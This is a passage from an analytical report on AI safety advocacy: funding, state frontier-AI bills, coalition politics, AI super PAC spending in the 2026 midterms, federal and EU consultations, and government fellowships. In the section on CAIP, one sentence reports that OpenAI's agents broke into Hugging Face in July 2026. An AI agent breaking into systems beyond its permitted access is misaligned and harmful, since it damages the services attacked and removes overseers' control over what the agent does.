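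The employee still thinks that funders' standards are too high. The funders employ about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, and they like projects with quick, concrete results, whereas a relationship with a congressional office may produce nothing for years and then matter a great deal. Because of tax law, many foundations also avoid giving to 501(c)(4) organisations such as CAIP.

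### Research or advocacy

CAIP's executive director estimated in 2025 that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that it should have three advocates for every researcher. On this view, people already understand the main problem, which is that AI companies gain from releasing a model early while the public bears most of the risk. A law could change that incentive, but more papers will not. García Martínez agrees that advocacy urgently needs more people and money, but does not treat the ratio as the main issue.

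The former CAIP employee guesses that direct advocacy received 2.5% of AI safety funding, or about $20 million a year, but thinks the share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%. The balance has probably shifted since then. Anthropic, for example, has become a large donor to Public First Action.

Funders can reasonably argue for caution, because a bad research project usually just wastes money, whereas bad advocacy can help pass a flawed law that is hard to repeal or turn a party against AI safety. Some people in the field think the latter happened under President Biden, when advocates worked with the administration on an executive order that the next president revoked. CAIP's director concluded instead that advocates should insist on sponsors from both parties. The former employee suggests giving laws an expiry date, so that legislators have to reconsider them.

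Other critics thought it was too early for a large advocacy effort, because nobody knew which policies would help, how to promote them or where to find enough experienced advocates. CAIP's director replied that some rules, such as requiring a company to get a second opinion before releasing a very expensive model, were clearly better than none. This is persuasive for modest rules but less so for a full licensing system, whose benefits and drawbacks depend on details that research could clarify. ControlAI's experience is a better answer to the doubts about promotion and staffing, since its advisers began without contacts and learned by holding meetings.

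They also relied on other people's research. A ControlAI briefing draws on experiments with deceptive models, international scientific reports and the CAIS statement. An advocate with nothing new to show would struggle to get a second meeting. Legislators are also unlikely to learn about research unless someone explains it to them. The best ratio of research to advocacy probably changes as evidence accumulates and more politicians take an interest.

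CAIP did not expect Congress to pass its model bill soon, so it planned to have the text ready, get to know the staff who would need it, and wait for a crisis. CAIP closed in 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and by the end of that month members of both parties had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. Nobody can know whether CAIP would have improved that bill if it had stayed open.

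## Sponsoring bills, building coalitions and spending in elections

Most American laws on frontier AI have come from the states, where a non-profit can brief legislators, write a bill, find someone to introduce it and manage the campaign until the governor signs or vetoes it.

### How a non-profit sponsors a bill

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that brings it to the legislature. (In New York and most other states, the word means the legislator who introduces it.) The sponsor works out what the law should do, often writes a first draft and looks for a legislator willing to be its author. The legislature's lawyers then put the text into legal form. The author decides which amendments to accept, so a sponsor needs an author who knows the subject and won't trade away the main provisions.

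The sponsor does much of the work that the author's staff don't have time to do. It finds witnesses for committee hearings, answers opponents' objections, collects letters of support and counts votes. Committee chairs often demand amendments before they will let a bill proceed, and the sponsor has to advise the author quickly on which ones would ruin it. If both houses pass the bill, supporters and opponents turn to the governor, who has about a month to decide on bills passed at the end of a session. Almost all of this counts as lobbying, so charities tend to leave it to a 501(c)(4) sister organisation.

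### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Encode, the CAIS Action Fund and Economic Security California Action sponsored it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm.

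OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. In August Wiener accepted amendments, some of them proposed by Anthropic, that removed a planned state agency for frontier models and stopped the attorney general from suing over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI remained opposed. Both houses passed the bill, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, as did a similar number of actors and other entertainers. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering how people would use them.

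Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise the state on frontier AI. They reported in June 2025, and their recommendations on transparency and whistleblowers became the core of SB 53, which Wiener had begun as a much smaller bill. Encode co-sponsored it too, and negotiated to include unreleased models that a company uses internally. Including them has become more important now that the leading companies' best models are often unreleased. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

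Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, argues that SB 1047 had to fail for SB 53 to succeed. The first bill gave Encode allies and a working relationship with Wiener's office, and it made frontier AI a familiar subject in the state capital. Newsom said the bill had "created its own weather system". The steps from the veto to the expert group and then to SB 53 are better documented than most claims about influence, but they don't show that SB 1047 had to fail. If a milder bill could have passed in 2024, as one of the drafters believed, California would have had a law a year earlier.

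### New York and Illinois

Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote New York's RAISE Act, which Encode supported. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's SB 53. It prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The agreed changes removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that developers with annual revenue above $500 million must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

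Illinois then adopted the kind of audit requirement that California had dropped. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Bill | Fate | Main duties | Change from earlier bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in September 2024 | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, annual audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection, no release of unreasonably risky models | – |
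| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Drops the release prohibition, the shutdown duty and audits |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Shortens California's reporting deadline |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's and New York's | Adds annual independent audits from 2028 |

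Revanur thinks these laws are useful because they give large states the staff and legal powers to act quickly if the federal government doesn't. She also expects each law to make the next one easier to pass, since governors are more comfortable following a precedent. She accepts that many developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, and a sceptic could say that the laws mostly require companies to do what they already did.

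Illinois's audits support this. New York's experience is less encouraging, because Hochul used California's law to justify asking for less. A precedent can reassure a nervous governor, but it also gives companies a standard they can ask other states not to exceed.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Sponsoring SB 53 brought Encode into conflict with OpenAI. In August 2025, while the bill was still before the legislature, a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, at his home. OpenAI wanted documents for its lawsuit with Elon Musk, including Encode's communications about SB 53. It also subpoenaed several other non-profits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies.

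OpenAI said that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and that it wanted to know whether Musk was funding OpenAI's critics. Encode said Musk was not funding it. A company in a lawsuit can legitimately ask who is paying for an intervention against it, but it is less clear why OpenAI needed a non-profit's communications about a state bill. Calvin regarded the demand as intimidation.

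Encode's staff worried that OpenAI would obtain their text messages and that private conversations with legislators would leak. Such leaks are a serious threat to a bill's sponsor, because legislators and whistleblowers may stop talking to an organisation that cannot keep their conversations private. But Calvin's public account of the episode in October brought Encode more attention than it had ever had. Revanur condemned the tactic but kept her criticism measured, because she expected Encode to face OpenAI's lobbyists in every state for years. She has since seen signs that the company is softening towards regulation, which she attributes partly to dissent among its staff.

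### The fight over state laws

All of these laws would have been at risk if Congress had passed the moratorium proposed in 2025. In May the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Senators then tied the ban to federal broadband money, so that a state would lose funds if it regulated AI. A late compromise would have shortened the ban to five years and made exceptions for child safety and for performers' control of their voices and likenesses. The compromise collapsed when Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had helped negotiate it, withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

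The moratorium's opponents had little in common beyond wanting to protect state laws. Nashville's singers wanted to keep Tennessee's rules on voice cloning. Parents whose children had come to harm wanted states to regulate chatbots, Republican governors objected to losing their powers, and AI safety organisations were trying to pass SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Because the moratorium covered everything, they all had a reason to oppose it, even if they disagreed about what AI policy should be. Exceptions for some groups would have left the others without protection.

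Encode began as a network of student volunteers but struggled to turn their energy into results. It shifted to bringing together groups that already had a stake in AI policy, and Revanur thinks many of them would not have found one another without active coordination. She says the supporters of preemption never built a comparable alliance because industry groups and the White House disagreed about how much to concede. They have kept trying, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

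### Why it is harder to agree on a bill

In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht objects that the coalition is good at stopping bills but too broad to agree on one to support. His example is the Great American AI Act, a draft federal law that the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published in 2026. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal ones, made them easier to enforce and given more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development.

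Prominent AI safety groups rejected the draft, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, the ads ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

Leicht sees why the groups did this. Unions, child-safety campaigners and populists would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules about catastrophic risk, so an AI safety organisation that bargained over preemption would risk losing the allies who had defeated the moratorium. Leicht liked the draft but thinks it would probably have failed anyway. Leicht worries more about other politicians who care about frontier safety and are willing to compromise, because they have now seen a colleague attacked for trying.

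Defenders of the coalition have two replies, both of which Leicht takes seriously. One is that the coalition benefits from waiting, because public concern is growing and each new state law improves the deal that Congress will eventually have to offer. The other is that Democrats are the party most likely to regulate technology, and no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child-safety groups, industry and public opinion all at once. Revanur has also found that allies who trust Encode's analysis become more willing to negotiate over particular provisions, so a coalition that can only oppose proposals at first may later be able to agree on some.

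In September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals tried to set out what they were for. Their letter to the Senate's leaders, which ARI (2026) published, asked for three things in any federal law:

- The government, rather than the companies, would set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators would have to audit models, including before companies used them internally.
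- Federal rules would be a minimum, leaving states free to go further.

The signatories ranged from FLI, Encode and the CAIS Action Fund to Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Bores also signed. So did Malo Bourgon of MIRI, although nothing in the letter would stop the development of superintelligence.

The letter meets part of Leicht's objection, since its first two requests are substantive and would go beyond California's law. However, the signatories left out the points that usually split coalitions, such as which models the rules would cover, who would enforce them and what the penalties would be. They also refused in advance the exchange at the centre of the Trahan-Obernolte draft. Their group was narrower than the one that beat the moratorium, with no trade union and few conservative organisations.

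Waiting for a stronger bill looks more promising since the midterms. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than Trahan and Obernolte's in early 2027, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption. Trahan is still pressing for a law, and argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver the guardrails that voters backed. But any bill will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and each year without federal rules is a serious loss for an organisation that expects dangerous AI within a few years.

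### How the election money worked

A bill's sponsor needs legislators who will vote for it, and in 2025 both sides of the AI debate began spending heavily to influence who gets elected. Super PACs mostly buy advertising for or against candidates. This can help elect allies, but much of their power comes from deterring other legislators, who may decide not to provoke a super PAC after seeing it spend millions against a colleague.

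Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, copied the approach of the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Its largest backers are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. The group wants a single federal law to replace state rules. Public First, founded a few months later to oppose it, supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Each has one committee for Democrats, another for Republicans, and an affiliated 501(c)(4) that does not have to name its donors.

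Separate committees allow a network to campaign on whatever suits each district. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. In Utah, Leading the Future's Democratic committee praised a candidate who had "fought back against MAGA", while an advertisement in Texas called a Republican a "MAGA warrior". A voter could watch either advertisement without learning that AI was the reason for it.

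Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, concentrated on punishing opponents. Gage classes them as AI populists rather than AI safety organisations. Guardrails draws on AI company employees and teachers' unions, and wants to make the industry's money a liability for any candidate who benefits from it. In October its sister organisation, Guardrails Action, warned politicians to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they would not commit to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

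### The Bores primary

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where Leading the Future made Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, its first major target. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million of that $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, whom Leicht describes as the presumptive nominee from the start.

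Both sides could call this a failure. Public First spent more than its rival and didn't get its candidate into Congress. Leading the Future defeated Bores, but Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Leading the Future's attacks on Bores also made him better known and drew national attention to the industry's spending.

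Public First's side would say that it had to fight, because an easy win for Leading the Future would have taught every legislator to fear that group. Leicht concedes that this may have been true in 2026, but thinks such contests do lasting damage. Congressional leaders have encouraged members to avoid taking positions on AI, and candidates have declined to discuss it. Leicht proposes spreading the money across many organisations with different politics, so that opponents have no single network to attack and a Republican can support AI safety without taking money from a group that Republicans distrust. Public First has tried some of this itself. In July it announced a $15 million project to build support for safeguards among conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

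Leading the Future grew more cautious after New York. Sledge reported in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Brockman withdrew a planned gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and the main committee reported no new donations for the third quarter. Hashim and Irwin found that the network had spent $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a Republican co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. This seems at odds with the network's aim of discouraging regulation, though it may have wanted to stay on good terms with a candidate who was going to win.

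### How much each side spent

By Gage's count, super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections by 6 November. Committees that favour safety rules, including the populist groups as well as Public First and its allies, spent $44.4 million. The industry side spent $27.9 million.

These totals are approximate. In mid-October, Hashim and Irwin put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million, slightly more than Gage's figure for the whole industry side three weeks later. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives $250 million for AI and cryptocurrency committees together and $170 million for cryptocurrency alone. That leaves about $80 million for AI, about $8 million more than Gage found. The committees' post-election reports, due by 3 December, should narrow the gap.

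Figures for money raised are even less reliable than figures for money spent. Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In July, White's election tracker at Citation Needed showed $75.8 million across Leading the Future's three main super PACs. Pledges and money held by the affiliated non-profit may explain the difference. Announcing the larger figure was also useful, because a committee can frighten legislators more easily if it looks rich.

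### Results in a Democratic wave

| Group | Approach | General-election results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Support candidates who favour light federal rules | Lost three competitive races; won safe seats and one other Florida seat |
| Public First | Support candidates in both parties who favour safeguards | Four Democrats won; one Republican won and four lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Oppose candidates friendly to the AI industry | All six targets lost |
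| Guardrails Alliance | Oppose candidates whom the industry supports | All five targets lost |

These are Gage's results, but Hashim counts only one of Leading the Future's races as competitive, the South Carolina Senate election. A win rate therefore depends heavily on how a competitive race is defined. Committees can also improve their record by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. White found that Fairshake, which advertised a success rate of about 92%, had won all 74 of its safe or likely races but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

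Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", in a statement quoted in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its own record suggests that the results depended more on party than on its support. The network used the same message about safeguards throughout, but won with all four of the Democrats whom Gage lists and lost with four of its five Republicans. In Florida's 25th district, it backed the Republican, Scott Singer, who lost to a Democrat supported by Leading the Future.

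Democrats won by margins that Hashim compares to the election after Watergate, so almost any group that opposed Republicans in close races would have looked effective. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails both targeted Jon Husted, the Ohio senator, so their eleven victories involved ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. If the Democratic wave alone gave each of the nine an 85% chance of losing, and their races were independent, the chance that all nine would lose without AI money was 0.85⁹, or about 23%. In practice, the same national mood affects every race, which makes it more likely that all nine would lose.

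The Ohio race also shows that money can do little against such a mood. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Husted's opponent, Sherrod Brown, out of the Senate, and Brown won. Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million for all of its races combined. The part of that sum it spent in Ohio seems unlikely to have decided the race when $64 million on the other side did not.

Two results are harder to attribute to the Democratic wave. Jimmy Gomez, a target of Guardrails, was a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, so a good year for his party doesn't explain his defeat. But he had been through close races before and may have been vulnerable anyway. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won the San Francisco seat that Pelosi was leaving. Democrats would have held it in any year, and Public First gave $3 million in October alone to a super PAC supporting him. But Wiener was already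 well known in the city, which he had represented in the state senate for almost a decade.

*AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), calls AI's effect on the congressional results unclear. It notes that in surveys, more voters cited government corruption and the cost of living than AI and data centres. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

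Better evidence would come from comparing similar districts where the committees did and did not advertise, or from polling voters before and after a campaign. Without it, the strongest claim for the safety side's spending is the more modest one that Leading the Future, having lost its most prominent races, will find it harder to convince legislators that regulating AI would end their careers, as it set out to do. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the group. That could matter more to a federal bill than any one seat, even if the wave was the main cause of the group's losses.

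### Anthropic's $40 million

Critics say that Anthropic's money makes AI safety advocacy a vehicle for one company. Futurism describes Public First Action, the network's 501(c)(4), as "backed solely by Anthropic". In the conservative *Washington Examiner*, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) makes a broader charge about organisations that warn of AI's dangers. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) groups Anthropic with OpenAI, Andreessen and Horowitz among a small number of donors who have given more than $180 million to affect the election. It objects to companies paying to choose their own regulators, regardless of which rules they prefer.

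A company might want regulation for selfish reasons. Rules modelled on its existing practices would cost it little but burden competitors that had spent less on safety. Revanur acknowledged that many developers already published safety plans, which makes this motive more plausible for laws like SB 53.

Public First Action has backers other than Anthropic, contrary to the claim that the company is its only one. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic had given $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic later gave another $20 million, but even if nobody else gave anything after June, the company would have supplied less than 40% of the total. Anthropic also stipulated, as Sledge reports, that its gift could not be used on elections, so its money should not have paid for the super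 PACs' advertising.

The concern remains despite both points. A restricted gift that covers an organisation's policy work lets it spend other donations on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to one of the network's super PACs (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*), and some of the company's researchers contributed too. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the remaining money came from people with Anthropic shares, because Public First Action does not have to publish a full list of donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* argues that this lack of disclosure weakens the network's complaints about its rival's honesty.

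*AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the Campaign Legal Center has complained to the Federal Election Commission about two committees of Leading the Future, Public First's rival. The complaint alleges that the committees passed over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence, concealing who finally received it. Public First could gain an advantage over its rival by voluntarily naming its large donors.

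The charge is much weaker against AI safety organisations in general. FLI and MIRI depend on other wealthy donors, and both want to prohibit the superintelligence that Anthropic is trying to build. A company would gain little by funding calls for such a ban. The organisations that signed the September letter wanted government standards and compulsory audits, which would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors.

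Public First is more exposed because it does so much of the field's electoral work. Leicht notes that when Anthropic looked for a political group to fund, few established ones existed. Anthropic's money made Public First larger, which helped it attract more. A donor in that position can have influence without giving orders, because staff can work out which policies might drive away their largest known contributor. The best test of Public First's independence will be how it responds to a bill that its other supporters want and Anthropic opposes.

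## Advising government agencies and placing experts in them

Laws on AI usually leave officials to decide many details, such as what a safety test must cover or which incidents a company has to report. AI safety organisations try to influence these decisions by answering consultations, giving technical advice and helping experts find jobs in government. Public support counts for less here than it does with elected politicians, because officials drafting rules can make more use of precise suggestions than of petition signatures.

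### From a request for comments to a final text

In the United States, an agency seeking advice often starts with a request for information, a public notice that describes a subject and invites anyone to reply by a deadline. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued one in February 2025 for the AI Action Plan, a strategy that President Trump had ordered the month before. People and organisations could each send one reply of up to 15 pages by 15 March. The White House (2025) counted more than 10,000 replies.

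IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that only about 755 replies came from organisations and academics. Individuals sent more than 9,000, nearly all of which raised concerns about AI companies infringing copyright when they train models. The final plan, published on 23 July, did not mention copyright.

In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Dean Ball, the plan's main author, said that a small share of the comments were extremely useful to him, including specific proposals on power for data centres. He wanted each part of the plan to list actions that federal agencies could take with their existing powers and budgets. A comment that named the agency, the action and the legal authority was therefore nearly ready to use. Dairy farmers' groups gave Ball perspectives he had never considered, but he left out a section on agriculture because he had too few proposals he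 was confident in.

By late April, about six weeks after the deadline, the draft was roughly 75% the same as the published version. Ball then spent two and a half months negotiating with agencies. He sent each one the passages that concerned it, and when agencies disagreed, he decided, because he "held the pen". Outsiders had no formal way to comment at this stage, but an expert working inside an agency might have had one.

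Ball also did most of his research for the plan before he joined the White House, which he considers a poor place to develop new ideas. An organisation whose papers he had read a year earlier may have influenced him more than one that sent an excellent comment in March.

Governments vary in how well they explain what they did with public comments. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares the American consultation with those in Colombia and Australia. Colombia published its final AI roadmap six days after its consultation closed. The government said citizens had improved the text, but the final version kept the draft's structure and content. Australia linked public concerns to particular measures and responded to individual submissions. The US gave few specifics about who had commented and what they had said.

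A smaller consultation can be easier to follow. The experts whose advice led to California's SB 53 received just over 60 submissions on their draft. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summarises the feedback and explains how the experts used it, but does not identify who made which point.

### FLI's submission and the final plan

In *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, Van Beek (2025) set out the requests of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Van Beek, FLI's chief government affairs officer, had spent 20 years advising John Thune, now the Senate majority leader, and wrote with a Republican White House in mind. Under the first heading, Van Beek asked the government to "protect the presidency" from losing power to a rival or to an AI that nobody controls. The table compares FLI's main requests with the plan's final text, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action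 Plan* (2025).

| FLI's request | What the plan contains | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A moratorium on AI that could escape human control | Faster development, plus research on controlling AI | None |
| Government visibility into superintelligent systems | Evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers | Partial |
| Compulsory off-switches | Research on control, but no such duty | None |
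| Strong antitrust enforcement against large AI companies | A review of Federal Trade Commission cases that might burden AI innovation | Opposite direction |
| A ban on AI with superhuman powers of persuasion | Nothing | None |
| A council of religious representatives to advise on AI | Nothing | None |
| Tracking of job losses by the Labor Department, state by state | A research hub in the Labor Department to study AI's effect on jobs | Close |
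| Export controls on the most dangerous models, including open ones | Encouragement for developers to release open models | Opposite direction |
| Chips that reveal their location and stop working without a renewed licence | A study of location checks on advanced chips | Partial |
| Privileged access to the power grid only for AI companies with verified security | Security standards for data centres that do military and intelligence work | Slight |
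| A whistleblower programme | Nothing | None |
| Compulsory reporting of security incidents, within 72 hours if critical | Encouragement to share information about AI vulnerabilities | Partial |

The plan included none of FLI's proposed bans or new duties on developers. Where it overlaps with FLI's proposals, it mostly gives the government more information about models, jobs or chips. One reason is that the plan relied on existing powers, whereas some of FLI's requests needed new laws. The administration also wanted fewer rules, and more careful drafting would not have persuaded it to adopt a moratorium.

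Some of what remained was valuable to people worried about severe risks. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), Charlie Bullock of the non-profit Institute for Law & AI singled out the section on evaluating frontier models for praise.

### Why a match does not prove influence

FLI's submission and the plan both call for AI free from ideological bias, a phrase that comes from Trump's January order, which Van Beek cites. IAPP found that few of the organisations that commented had made this a priority, so the White House was probably following its own agenda rather than responding to FLI.

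The other matches have similar problems. Many people wanted the government to study AI's effect on jobs, and an administration that promised a "worker-first AI agenda" could easily have thought of it unprompted. Location checks on chips also had other supporters, including Senator Tom Cotton, who introduced a bill in May 2025 to require them.

Respondents also had to let the government reuse their text "without attribution". ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) gives the same permission as FLI's. A missing credit therefore does not rule out influence. Better evidence would be an unusual phrase that appeared first in a submission and then in the plan, a change between two dated drafts, or an official's account of where an idea came from. Ball confirms in his interview that some comments helped, but does not identify the ones on data-centre power that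 he found so useful.

### Drafting the EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts general duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a straightforward way to show that they comply with the law. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* compares the drafting process to the work of a standards body, but with fewer formal rules.

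Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had signed FLI's 2023 letter. Nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The chairs published a first draft on 14 November and a second five weeks later, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Participants could comment during working group meetings or in writing within two weeks. This suited organisations such as MIRI, whose researchers took part, because their staff could already analyse a technical draft.

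Campaigners and companies both complained about access. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, had found that model providers had their own workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies took part, while civil society had more limited access. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati objected in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. Late access is especially valuable because other participants have little time left to respond.

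On the other side, an article published by IAPP complained that providers made up only about 4% of the participants and deserved a larger role, since they would have to follow the code. Both complaints could be correct, because providers were only about 40 of the 1,000 participants, but a separate workshop with the chairs gives a company far more time than a large meeting would. The AI Act also treats the groups differently. Under Article 56, quoted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, the EU's AI Office may invite providers to participate in drafting, while civil society "may support the process".

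Meta called the second draft of the code "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The final code, published in July 2025, still asks developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of losing control over them, and Meta refused to sign it. IAPP reported that industry groups mostly still found the code too restrictive, while safety advocates thought the drafters had conceded too much to technology companies.

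It is hard to trace a particular clause to a non-profit. One person used AskTheEU, a website for requesting official documents, to ask for lists of the organisations and experts who took part in each round, but even complete lists would show only who had the chance to influence the text.

### Technical advice between consultations

Agencies also need technical help between consultations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance, such as its AI Risk Management Framework, which many organisations praised in their comments on the Action Plan. NIST usually publishes a full draft, invites comments and then revises it, as it did in 2024 and 2025 with guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. Outside experts can therefore propose better definitions or point out tests that would not work. Voluntary guidance can also acquire legal force.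 A Texas law, for example, lets companies cite their compliance with NIST's framework as part of a defence.

The Action Plan created more opportunities for regular contact. It directed NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to discuss evaluations, and called on a NIST consortium to help develop new ways of measuring AI systems. Non-profits that test models have the most to offer at such meetings, while a campaign group without technical staff would find it hard to contribute.

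The UK AI Security Institute has relied on outside experts from the start. It grew out of the taskforce that Ian Hogarth chaired. In 2023 the taskforce worked with the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities. Its advisory board included Bengio and Paul Christiano, who then ran the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Jade Leung, who had worked at GovAI and OpenAI, became the institute's chief technology officer.

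This work can shape how a government tests AI, but it doesn't give the government power to act on the results. The institute cannot order a company to delay a model. Non-profits that depend on an agency for contracts or access may be reluctant to criticise it in public.

### How the Horizon fellowships work

A secondment places an outside expert in a government office for a limited time, usually while another organisation pays their salary. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit, runs a large programme of this kind for specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. More than 80 fellows had taken up full-time placements since 2022, according to its early 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*.

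Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the fellowship process for people starting in 2027. Applicants don't need policy experience. They answer written questions, attend interviews, provide references and complete a short paid work test. Successful applicants spend January to March in part-time training on how the federal government works and how to write for policymakers. They then apply to host offices with Horizon's help, and nearly all find a place.

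Past hosts of Horizon fellows include the Commerce and State Departments, the Senate Commerce Committee, the House committee on China and several think tanks. Rutgers University also lists the White House and the Department of War. Junior fellows can work only at think tanks. The host directs each fellow's work, and Horizon pays the fellow. A standard fellow receives $130,000 a year, plus $17,000 towards benefits and $3,000 for professional development, so the host gets an expert without spending about $150,000 on pay and allowances.

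Horizon says that more than 90% of its former fellows have moved into full-time policy and government roles. TechCongress, an older programme, had placed 130 technologists in Congress by late 2025, and 30 of them had become full-time congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). The two figures are not directly comparable, because TechCongress counts only jobs in Congress. The largest effect of both programmes may be that they give fellows a way into careers that last much longer than the placement.

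### Politico's investigation and what has changed

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Each of Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Critics feared that the network would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner.

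Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied to such criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy had provided almost $3 million for the first group of fellows, but Zwetsloot said he had run the programme independently. Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. He added that some former employees of AI companies were quite critical of those companies.

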